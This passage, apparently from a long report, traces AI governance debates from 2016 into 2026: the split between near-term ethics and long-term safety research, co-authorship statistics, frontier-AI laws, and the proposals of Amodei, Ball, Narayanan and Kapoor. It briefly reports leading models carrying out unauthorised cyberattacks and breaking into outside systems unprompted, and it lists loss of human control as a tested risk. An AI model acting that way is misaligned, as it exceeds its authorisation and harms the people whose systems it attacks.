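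MIRI, a Californian non-profit that studies how to control superhuman AI, called the outcome "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The group was devoted to the long-term problem but seemed content with a few pages out of dozens, which suggests that the two camps were not yet fighting over official attention.

### Stanford's city of 2030

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence asked its panel to consider a typical North American city in 2030. The panel covered transport, household robots, health care, education, poor communities, public safety, work and entertainment. It did not cover military AI, which was outside the study's focus on city life. The panel saw no imminent threat to humanity from AI, and warned that public fear might slow AI's development or drive it underground. Karnofsky had given a similar warning about early regulation.

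It recommended building up AI expertise at every level of government, removing obstacles to research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects, and spending more on such research. The second recommendation mattered a good deal to people who studied bias, because some readings of American hacking and copyright law left it unclear whether an academic or journalist could legally take a company's system apart to see how it treated people.

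Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone, who had chaired the study's standing committee and its panel, defended the choice of subject two years later in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018). They wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". They argued that driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms, so people go wrong when they generalise from one success to the next. The panel had deliberately given little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. Grosz and Stone admitted that a hurried schedule had left the panel less varied in geography and academic field than they wanted. They also credited the panel with helping to shape the White House workshops, though these had finished before its report came out.

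The panel also looked beyond the near term. It thought AI was highly unlikely to replace all human jobs within a generation. In the long run, however, it thought most citizens' labour might be worth too little to pay for an acceptable standard of living, and it suggested that countries might need something like a guaranteed basic income. This is close to the scenario about jobs in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. The panel had already set aside superintelligence, which suggests that researchers could do so and still have reason to consider transformative AI.

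### The Partnership on AI, AI Now and Calo's roadmap

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to share good practice and address ethical concerns. According to its *Progress Through Partnership*, its first working groups, in 2018, included groups on fairness, transparency and accountability, on safety-critical AI, and on labour. It later published guidance both for people working on the harms of existing AI and for those preparing for transformative AI. In 2020 it criticised the use of a racially biased tool for assessing prisoners, and in 2021 it published norms for deciding what AI research to release, the question that GPT-2 had raised.

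AI Now was more explicit about its focus on the near term. It began as the last of the White House workshops, held with New York University on 7 July 2016, and its full title included the words "in the Near Term". Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google turned it into a research institute at the university the following year. Crawford had already made the best-known objection to Bostrom's subject, calling it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", which Baum quoted that October. Baum reported that many AI researchers had also reacted badly to the focus on superintelligence, since no existing system was anywhere near it.

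The law professor Ryan Calo had sat on the Stanford panel and co-founded the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab. His *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) set out a roadmap for policymakers and scholars. Boing Boing (2017) described it as a well-ordered list of questions rather than a set of answers. The same description would fit the agenda Dafoe drafted that July.

Calo set superintelligence aside because he did not think AI threatened human existence in the foreseeable future, and because he thought that giving the idea too much attention could distract policymakers from more immediate harms. Yet most of his subjects have a counterpart in Dafoe's agenda.

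| Calo's subject | Nearest question in Dafoe's agenda |
|---|---|
| Justice and equity, including important decisions about individuals | No close match, though Dafoe asked how countries might share future wealth |
| Use of force | Could autonomous weapons free dictators from depending on soldiers? |
| Safety and certification | How much would it cost to make advanced AI reliably safe? |
| Privacy | Could cheap surveillance help a regime find its opponents early? |
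| Taxation and lost jobs | If countries cut taxes to attract AI companies, how will they support people who lose work? |

The real difference between the two agendas is in the first row. Dafoe's four sources of catastrophe all concern whole societies, so they do not include a court misjudging one defendant.

### The case against the long-term agenda

The critics could point to people AI had already harmed. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software used in American courts wrongly marked black defendants as likely future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. A photo-captioning program had labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas, although it had been accurate on most photographs in tests. In 2018 *Gender Shades*, a paper by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes about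 darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. Julia Angwin, one of the reporters on the ProPublica story, later called the paper a landmark study.

Work on the harms of existing AI did not depend on a forecast. The harms fell mostly on people with little power to object, and some remedies were already available, such as testing a system on different groups before using it. By contrast, researchers working on transformative AI could not measure their effect on the future, as Dewey admitted.

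Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and in 2022 she wrote an article accusing effective altruists of promoting a dangerous form of AI safety. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, cite the article as a source for what they call the distraction argument. According to this argument, talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to extreme but improbable risks leaves less for harms that are happening now, and the people who suffer those harms are asked to wait until someone has dealt with the speculative ones.

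A second complaint was about who decided. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied how people concerned with AI safety formed and spread their ideas through online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In a 2024 study, they concluded that several overlapping groups had become one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. A student might join a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, take the community's careers advice, and end up building language models at a company while reading safety research on the community's forums. Such people now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, and they bring the community's assumptions with them. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* uses the study to explain much of today's research and policymaking.

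In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, the sociologists Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) describe effective altruists as a narrow group, mostly white men aged 25 to 34 who live in the United States or Britain. Over 90% have a degree. One of the three sociologists interviewed 46 people in effective altruism and related movements between 2016 and 2021, and later 15 more about AI safety.

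Their most telling example is the label "neglected tropical diseases", which specialists invented to distinguish illnesses such as leprosy and dengue from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which attracted more money. An effective altruist who had studied philosophy, politics and economics, and had never worked on these diseases, combined the two groups in his calculations because malaria also seemed underfunded to him. Another effective altruist told the researchers that the founders of the movement's main causes were all self-taught.

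Karnofsky found AI risk neglected partly because he counted only work on transformative AI. If he had also counted everyone who studied the harms of existing AI, the field would have looked larger, and a grant to an expert on biased courtroom software might have looked like part of it. This choice of category had large effects because a single organisation supplied so much of the money.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a milder version of the complaint. People worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities. This helped them escape some of academia's bad habits, but perhaps also lost them some of its strengths, probably including peer review by strangers. A reviewer who depends on the same funder as the author has less reason to ask whether the whole subject deserves funding.

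### Did the critics draw the line in the right place?

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that splitting the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake and that the connections between them deserved more attention. In 2020 Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that the two labels combine several separate questions.

Facial recognition raises both near-term and long-term concerns. The technology already exists, but its worst effects are distant and uncertain. A government could use it for decades to track its opponents, and a regime that nobody can remove is about as severe as any outcome on Dafoe's list. A researcher who audits such a system for racial bias and one who worries about lasting dictatorship may need the same information about who bought it and what it can do. They may still disagree about the remedy, because making the software more accurate for every ethnic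 group helps people it would have misidentified but also makes it more effective for a dictator.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that AI safety means any research intended to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On that view, Gebru is a safety researcher. They find the view appealing but in tension with how people in the field talk about their work. The dispute is therefore partly about how to define "AI safety", and the definition affects who gets invited to meetings and who can apply for grants.

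Critics who make the distraction argument also tend to describe extreme risks as very unlikely. Karnofsky gave transformative AI a 10% chance, which is not remote, though he considered an AI catastrophe much less likely. If he was roughly right, the critics needed to show that the early work was useless rather than that its subject was far-fetched. They had some grounds for saying so, because the researchers were prepared to recommend so little.

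Ahmed and her colleagues show how a set of beliefs spread through a small network, not that the beliefs are false. They did not study the AI ethics community in the same depth, so their work doesn't show whether that community is any less bound together by its own conferences, funders and friendships. The worry is also older than the network, since the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Taillandier and colleagues add that effective altruists disagree a good deal among themselves. One interviewee doubted that expected value worked at all for the far future and compared the figures to "magic numbers".

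Some of the replies criticized AI ethics in turn. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument," according to which calls for justice or inclusion may be right but are too vague for an engineer to build into a system. This argument is somewhat persuasive against general statements of principle, but much less so against *Gender Shades*, which gave companies a measurable fault to correct.

### How far do the two groups work together?

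Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of the papers contained only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both.

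They mapped who had written with whom, using the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of the collaborations they counted, 83.1% stayed within one group. If the authors who had written only on safety or only on ethics had picked co-authors at random, about half would have. To test other results, they kept the map of collaborations fixed, shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors, and measured again.

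| Measure | Actual network | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of one safety and one ethics author linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest routes between the groups that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest routes that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The separation between the two groups is real but smaller than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller stress that a few people connect the groups, but the lower rows of the table show that this would be nearly as true if the labels were meaningless. A few prolific authors connect almost everyone in this network, whatever the subject.

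The 83.1% figure also seems either to leave out the people most likely to work across the divide or to assign them to a side. These are the 51% of authors in the map who had used both kinds of term in their papers. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of collaborations stayed inside the group, and among ethics researchers, 68.2% did. These two figures agree exactly with the 83.1% if the count covers only links between authors placed in one group or the other.

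Co-authorship is also a demanding test, because people can read, cite and learn from each other without writing a paper together. The data come from mainly technical conferences, so they would leave out most of what GovAI or AI Now published, and they begin three years after the period when the two agendas took shape.

### Did the two agendas compete?

Work on transformative AI and work on the harms of existing AI competed for money less than critics supposed. Open Philanthropy chose among causes such as AI risk, pandemics, criminal justice and farm animal welfare, and its founders came from a movement that had started with global poverty. Taillandier and colleagues report that many effective altruist organisations moved their attention from poverty to AI. Without Open Philanthropy's interest in transformative AI, the money would more likely have gone to malaria nets or pandemic research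 than to audits of courtroom software. One exception was the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which also supported research on AI already in use. It helped pay for GovAI's work in 2018, and another applicant could presumably have used that money.

The complaint fits 2022 better, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX put large sums into long-term causes through its Future Fund before going bankrupt. In 2016 both groups had little money compared with AI research itself. The American government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, over 700 times the grant that launched the joint Oxford-Cambridge centre, and the Stanford panel thought society was spending too little on research of any kind into AI's social effects.

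Whether concern about superintelligence drew attention away from the harms of existing AI is harder to judge. Musk and Bostrom certainly got more headlines than most people who studied biased software, and space in the news is limited. But the main reports of 2016 gave nearly all their space to existing AI and its likely development over about 15 years. If governments then did little about biased software, concern about superintelligence is a poor explanation, since the same governments did even less about superintelligence.

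The two groups also wanted some of the same things. Brundage and the Stanford panel both asked governments to hire people who understood AI. Those hires could have both checked bail programs and assessed dangerous new models.

The two groups' interests conflicted more over openness than over money. Researchers looking for bias need access to companies' systems, and the Stanford panel wanted the law to make that access easier to get. Bostrom worried that publishing code and algorithms would eventually make the race between AI developers dangerously close. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to prevent misuse, it also kept the model from most of the outsiders who might have examined it for bias. Companies could have given such researchers access without publishing their models, and Brundage and his co-authors had suggested a similar arrangement in their report on malicious use.

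## How do the policy debates since 2023 differ from the early agenda?

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model that anyone could question in ordinary words, and two months later about 100 million people were using it. Teachers worried about homework, writers and programmers about their jobs, and safety researchers about what the next version might do. A single product raised problems that two groups of researchers had been studying separately.

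Much of the debate since then would have looked strange to someone who worked on AI policy in 2017.

| | About 2016 to 2018 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI under discussion | Systems that nobody had built | Products in daily use and the models that will follow them |
| Who takes part | A few dozen researchers, their funders and some officials | Heads of government, legislators, AI companies, campaigners and voters |
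| Usual output | Research questions, theoretical models and lists of aims | Bills, laws, executive orders and tests of AI models |
| Attitude to regulation | Probably too early | Widely accepted in some form, with disputes over how far it should go |
| Money | Research grants, mostly from one funder | Research grants, company lobbying and campaign funds |
| China | A country to understand and perhaps cooperate with | A rival to stay ahead of, and still a possible party to agreements |

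Most of these changes follow from the first. In 2016, an official who wanted to regulate transformative AI would have had no product to test. By 2023, there were products that looked like its forerunners, and the companies selling them had large investments to protect. The technology also kept changing during the debates. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), the public still knew AI best in 2024 for simple tasks such as looking up information and making pictures. The leading models of 2026 solve long problems by themselves and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

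Political spending on AI also grew. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict AI rules, with more than $100 million. That is about as much as CSET received in its first seven years. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the opposing side. Brundage was right when he argued in 2017 that some questions were easier to settle before people had interests to defend.

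### A pause, a proposal and a summit

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk, who had signed, announced a new AI company that July. But the institute that had paid Oxford and Cambridge researchers to study policy in 2015 was now campaigning for a specific policy, and Flynn's advice to wait for the research had lost its influence.

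In July, several of the early researchers made a more detailed proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). It called for safety standards, rules requiring developers to register and report what they were building, and ways to make them comply, possibly including licences. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but the paper limited the term to models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It argued that such models were hard to govern because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people misusing a model once it is in use, and models spread.

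This definition includes the word "could" because nobody would know whether a model was dangerous until developers tested it, so the rules had to cover models that might turn out to be harmless. To identify which models to cover, a regulator could start with those trained using a very large amount of computing power. This was more practical than using Karnofsky's term "transformative AI", which depends on a technology's effect on history. Nobody can observe that effect in advance, but a company knows how much computing power it will use before training starts. Computing power is still a rough guide, since better data or algorithms can produce a more capable model on the same machines, and Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was not yet precise enough for a law.

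Leung, Brundage and Avin were among the 24 authors, and Clark, Dafoe, Garfinkel, Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Toner gave comments. Seven authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so people at the companies that would need licences helped propose them. Their knowledge of how developers work was useful, but large companies can also afford licences more easily than small ones.

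In November 2023 the British government brought 28 countries, including the United States and China, together with the European Union at Bletchley Park. They signed a declaration that frontier AI might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also promised to keep cooperating on the risks, but the declaration did not commit them to any specific action. Britain also launched what is now its AI Security Institute.

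As Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer held much of the Senate's discussion of AI in private. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall that they objected to these off-the-record meetings at the time and still consider them a serious mistake. The early researchers had also developed their ideas in private workshops, but they had no power to make law.

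### The first laws

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models, and the Act became law in 2024. It requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. European law therefore covers both biased hiring software and catastrophic risks, which the two research camps of 2017 would have covered in separate reports.

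In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of scholars for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish their safety practices and outsiders check them. It also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and independent testers, and argued that lawmakers need not wait for harm before acting, because simulations, tests and the history of other technologies also count as evidence. Anderljung, Brundage and Toner reviewed the draft.

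Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires developers to publish safety plans and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires companies to get approval before releasing a model.

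### Why Amodei wants more than transparency

Anthropic supported both laws, and a similar one in Illinois. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, once one of Karnofsky's technical advisers, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why such laws were no longer enough. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. It did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it, so a law written then might have imposed pointless work and missed the main risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. If a company fixes requirements for future models, he thinks, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the effort. A legislature is much slower to change a law than a company is to change its policy.

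Transparency was his answer to the Collingridge dilemma. Companies would disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, and once the evidence showed where the danger lay, lawmakers could write narrow rules to deal with it. He thinks that moment came with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks alarmed governments in spring 2026. He now compares advanced models to aeroplanes, which an American agency must certify before they carry passengers, and proposes that:

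- An independent tester must examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
- The tests must cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse.
- The government may block or reverse a release if the tests show an unacceptable risk, but only on these grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism.
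- Developers must protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

The list of dangers has changed since 2023. The dangerous abilities that Anderljung and colleagues gave as examples included personalised disinformation, weapons, hacking and escape from human control. Amodei leaves out disinformation and adds automated research. Both changes fit the evidence from the years in between, when covert propaganda attracted few readers and AI began to speed up its own development.

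Amodei's account of why he waited is reasonable, but it does not show that transparency worked as planned. The evidence that changed his mind came from Anthropic's own model, and he names no discovery that the disclosure laws produced. California's law had applied for only about five months, so it may still produce some. He says Congress can take several years to act. A law prompted by the models of 2026 could therefore first apply to much more capable ones, and its four categories might look as dated by then as the 2023 list does now.

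He does not call for stricter controls yet. He writes that the most powerful systems may one day resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, but that policymakers should not get ahead of the evidence. He made the same argument for transparency in 2023 and now applies it to the next danger. Anyone who thinks governments acted too late on cyberattacks has reason to worry that they will be late again. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the details. It could pay for outside tests more easily than a new competitor, although its own models would be among the first that officials could block.

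### Ball and Clark on the cost of acting

Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, is more cautious about laws than Amodei. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, he writes that he might let a guess about the future affect his own plans, but needs much more confidence before he recommends a policy that will cost other people money. In 2024 he expected AI to create new biological and cybersecurity risks soon, but he opposed SB 1047 because he could not tell when or how they would arise. Models were then poor at examining and correcting their own reasoning, and Ball publicly promised to reconsider if that changed. After OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, he tested it for a few weeks and decided that this had changed. A year later he supported SB 53.

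Few people in this debate have said in advance what evidence would change their minds, and fewer have then changed them. Ball could also point to a flaw in SB 1047, which would have written a threshold for training computation into law. He thinks the threshold was out of date before Newsom vetoed the bill. Models such as o1 gain much of their ability from the computation they use while answering, which a training threshold does not cover.

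Ball and the California scholars, Bommasani and colleagues, agree that early rules are hard to undo. The scholars conclude that lawmakers should take care to make good choices early, while Ball concludes that they should make few. Ball also expected the politics of AI to become cruder and more populist as its effects spread. A reader of his essay saw this as a problem with waiting, suggesting that wise policies may be harder to pass by the time everyone can recognize them.

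Ball forecast the politics well, predicting that people would direct their anger at data centres and that specialists would become a small part of AI policy. In Hyperdimensional's *Dice in the Air*, he looked back on a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Copyright owners, child-safety groups, opponents of data centres and AI safety organisations all fought it, though they wanted very different things. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

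Clark (2025), still at Anthropic, imagines in *Import AI 410* how warnings about AI sound to a senior policymaker. The policymaker's morning includes a war in Europe, rising prices and a briefing on seventeen groups planning attacks. Then a worried young person with a doctorate says that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone will die unless the government acts. Clark thinks that people who believe this often fail to notice how crazy they sound.

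Anything the official does will have serious drawbacks. Export controls hurt a large industry and anger other countries. A new institute takes scarce staff from other work. Getting voluntary promises from companies means negotiating with people who know far more about the technology and can spend far more time on it. A new law uses up political favours, and whoever wrote it will be blamed for every side effect. If all of these measures work, the official will have prevented a disaster that most voters never expected, and the young expert will still consider them the minimum needed to buy time.

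Clark wrote this in April 2025, and part of it is now out of date because voters' priorities have changed. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls from the American elections of November 2026, in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. An official can now expect some reward for acting. But voters who are angry about electricity prices have not asked for a law to prevent loss of control of AI, and a politician could address their complaint without supporting one.

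### The case for treating AI as normal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI calls for much more ordinary policies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They argued that it may transform society, but over decades, because companies must build products, reorganise work and learn what goes wrong. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their factories around it. Someone could accept this view and still expect AI to become transformative in Karnofsky's sense. The disagreement is about how quickly that will happen and whether people will stay in control with existing tools.

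Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two kinds of policy. Nonproliferation limits who can have powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. Resilience limits the damage AI can do, whoever has it. They think nonproliferation will fail because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a given model keeps falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh controls. They also think it would leave fewer people in control of AI, and that a single leak could defeat it. They would prefer governments to fund better defences, and they support measures that would help however AI develops, such as disclosure rules, incident reports and technical experts in government. Brundage asked for such experts in 2017.

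In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* applied the argument to proposals to block releases. It set a higher standard of proof for any measure that acts before harm occurs, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Amodei's plan, published soon afterwards, would go through Congress and so would not bypass normal lawmaking. But it would still meet the first two conditions, because it would stop a company from selling a product partly on the grounds that criminals might misuse it.

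Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the history of software security. Programs that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years. Attackers could use them, but defenders knew their own systems better and gained more. Since freely available models are only months behind the best ones, they think blocking a release can gain a few months at most. They accept that even this may help if defenders use the time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly protected. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate competently, which the American government does not do well.

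The events of 2026 favour neither side completely. AI has found software flaws faster than people could repair them, so defenders can't count on the advantage they had with older tools. But blocking a model's release would not repair the flaws in any hospital's computers. The argument against burdening the innocent is weakest when the danger comes from the model itself. If a model breaks into outside systems without being told to, its developer is not an innocent party, and better passwords in schools are a poor substitute for testing the model first.

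*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, disputes the underlying forecast. It rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without first giving it the right goals. Recent evidence gives each camp some support. AI has advanced faster than most experts expected, but its effects on output and employment have so far been modest.

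### Washington after Mythos

American policy moved quickly once Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security. On 2 June the president signed an order asking developers to give the government access to certain models for 30 days before release. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* adds that the period was 90 days in earlier drafts, and that the final order explicitly rejects compulsory licences.

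Two days later, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would set federal rules for frontier developers and, for three years, override state laws on model development. Bullock called it the best federal plan yet for the safety of frontier models, but thought it would do more harm than good unless its override were narrower.

The next proposals were stricter. In July, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, set out a bill with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to her office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would also give the commerce secretary emergency powers to restrict a developer if a catastrophe seems imminent, and require yearly reports on whether the private bodies that check AI companies are independent of them. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe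 models* (2026) reports that by September Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would override state laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. In the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, licensing had been one option among several.

In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses, and two senators competed to lead them in the Senate. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates, asking them to make AI safety one of the party's three priorities (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Within a few lines, he raises young people's first jobs, farmers' water, war and terrorism, and he suggests that Congress consider a ban on AI that improves itself beyond human control. Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, replied with a plan that includes compulsory independent evaluation, liability for developers and tighter export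 controls (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Neither senator treated attention to near-term harms as coming at the expense of attention to long-term ones.

### Rivalry with China and the British proposal

Dafoe had listed China as a country that researchers badly needed to understand, and others feared that careless talk of a race might start one. Governments and companies now speak of the race openly. Amodei compares a country whose technology is three years behind powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members, denies them to adversaries, and admits other countries once they meet its standards. Narayanan and Kapoor regard American limits on chip exports as a modest measure that reasonable people can dispute, but they doubt that the limits will keep dangerous abilities out of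 reach for long.

The early race model helps show what is at stake in chip controls. In the model, when capabilities are known, safety equals the leader's lead divided by enmity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If export controls widen the lead to 0.4 and enmity stays the same, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. But if the controls also raise enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, higher than it was without the controls. Supporters of the controls tend to talk about the lead and opponents about enmity, but nobody has measured either.

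Britain has proposed an agreement that would have to include China. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to accept the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026) reports that he wants a deal in 2027 through the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States. The AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nothing reliably shows they will work on more powerful systems.

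EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed Manchester Compact that would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. That places it near the weaker end of the international bodies Dafoe listed in 2018, somewhere between setting standards and checking that countries follow them. It goes further than the Bletchley declaration, but Dafoe's doubts about checking compliance still apply.

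### Old fears and lost subjects

The fear of concentrated power has hardly changed. Amodei shares Dafoe's worry that autonomous weapons would obey unlawful orders, and wants the United States to ban their domestic use. He adds that companies can also become too powerful, citing the East India Company, and doubts that AI can safely be left entirely to either governments or companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear concentrated power, but expect licences to increase it by keeping the technology in a few hands. Bostrom considered much the same dispute over openness in 2016 and did not settle it.

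Other subjects now get less attention. The early researchers asked how everyone on Earth might share the wealth from superintelligence. Amodei discusses basic income and shares in national capital, but he would spread AI's benefits among the members of his coalition, so people in countries outside it would have a weaker claim than Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn gave them. Few legislators discuss what constitution a worldwide AI project should have, or whether competition might slowly erode what people value. They are dealing with electricity costs, chatbots for children and copyright, none of which was prominent in Dafoe's agenda.

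Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn treated votes for digital minds as a real puzzle for democracies, but policy debates since 2023 have hardly discussed the issue. Legislators who have taken up the legal status of AI have mostly tried to rule out personhood. A 2024 Utah law, for example, forbids the state's public bodies to recognise an AI, a plant or a body of water as a legal person.

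## Did the early work leave society better prepared?

Evidence on this question could come from the careers of people trained in the early years, the ideas that governments and companies took up, the readiness of institutions to act, and the harms prevented. Nobody can measure the prevented harms directly, because that would mean comparing the decade since 2016 with the same decade without this research. Careers, ideas and institutions are easier to check, but they are weaker evidence, because an official with the right training can still lack influence and a law can contain a good idea in a form too weak to matter.

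The people who did the early work naturally think it achieved something. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes how AI governance grew from a small team, based mainly at the institute, into a worldwide network of think tanks. Sandberg writes that world leaders now take seriously what people long considered "an eccentric pursuit". He admits that his history is not unbiased. It also can't show that the research caused the change, since ChatGPT would have made world leaders pay some attention anyway. Tracing particular decisions back to particular people and papers is a better test of the research's influence.

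### Britain's AI Security Institute

In 2018 Dafoe asked how to measure AI progress, and a year later OpenAI urged governments in its GPT-2 announcement to measure what AI could do. Britain set up a state body for this, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. Jade Leung, who had helped run GovAI in its first years and co-written its Windfall Clause paper, became the institute's chief technology officer.

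The early work probably helped supply some of the institute's staff, but the case that it led to the institute's creation is much weaker. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, decided to create it a year after ChatGPT came out, when several governments wanted a way to test new models. He might well have done so even if GovAI had never existed, but there would have been fewer candidates who had already spent years on the subject.

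The United States set up a similar centre at about the same time. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, although most of the leading AI companies are American. Officials in both countries could read the same research, so the difference in funding probably has more to do with politics than with ideas.

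### Company safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023. Amodei and Clark, by then two of the company's leaders, had both worked on the malicious-use report and the GPT-2 announcement. California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish such frameworks, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

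The early work has a fairly strong link to California's requirement for safety plans, more through people who took their concerns into a company than through any paper. Others also deserve credit. The evaluator METR, under an earlier name, helped develop the idea of company safety frameworks, and state senator Scott Wiener wrote California's bill. Companies also had their own reason to prefer rules they had largely written themselves. Without the early researchers, California might still have required safety plans, but it would have had no working examples to copy.

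Researchers from the field still help with the details. GovAI gave companies feedback on their frameworks in 2025, and two of its staff are among the 13 people who wrote *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the California law into practice.

### Computing thresholds in law

In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators could start with models trained using a very large amount of computing power. That October, President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. This is the weakest of the three links, even though the proposal and the rules match closely, because computing power is an obvious measure and officials could have thought of it themselves or heard it from the companies.

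Contact between researchers and legislators does not establish whether the early work left society better prepared. Sandberg's history includes a photograph of Bostrom talking with Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, but the caption dates it to 2024, and negotiators had agreed the Act's main terms in December 2023. GovAI's clearest contribution also came after that agreement, when its researchers forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds by 2028. The forecast helps officials judge whether a fixed threshold will soon cover far more models than they intended.

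### Brundage's verdicts in 2024 and 2026

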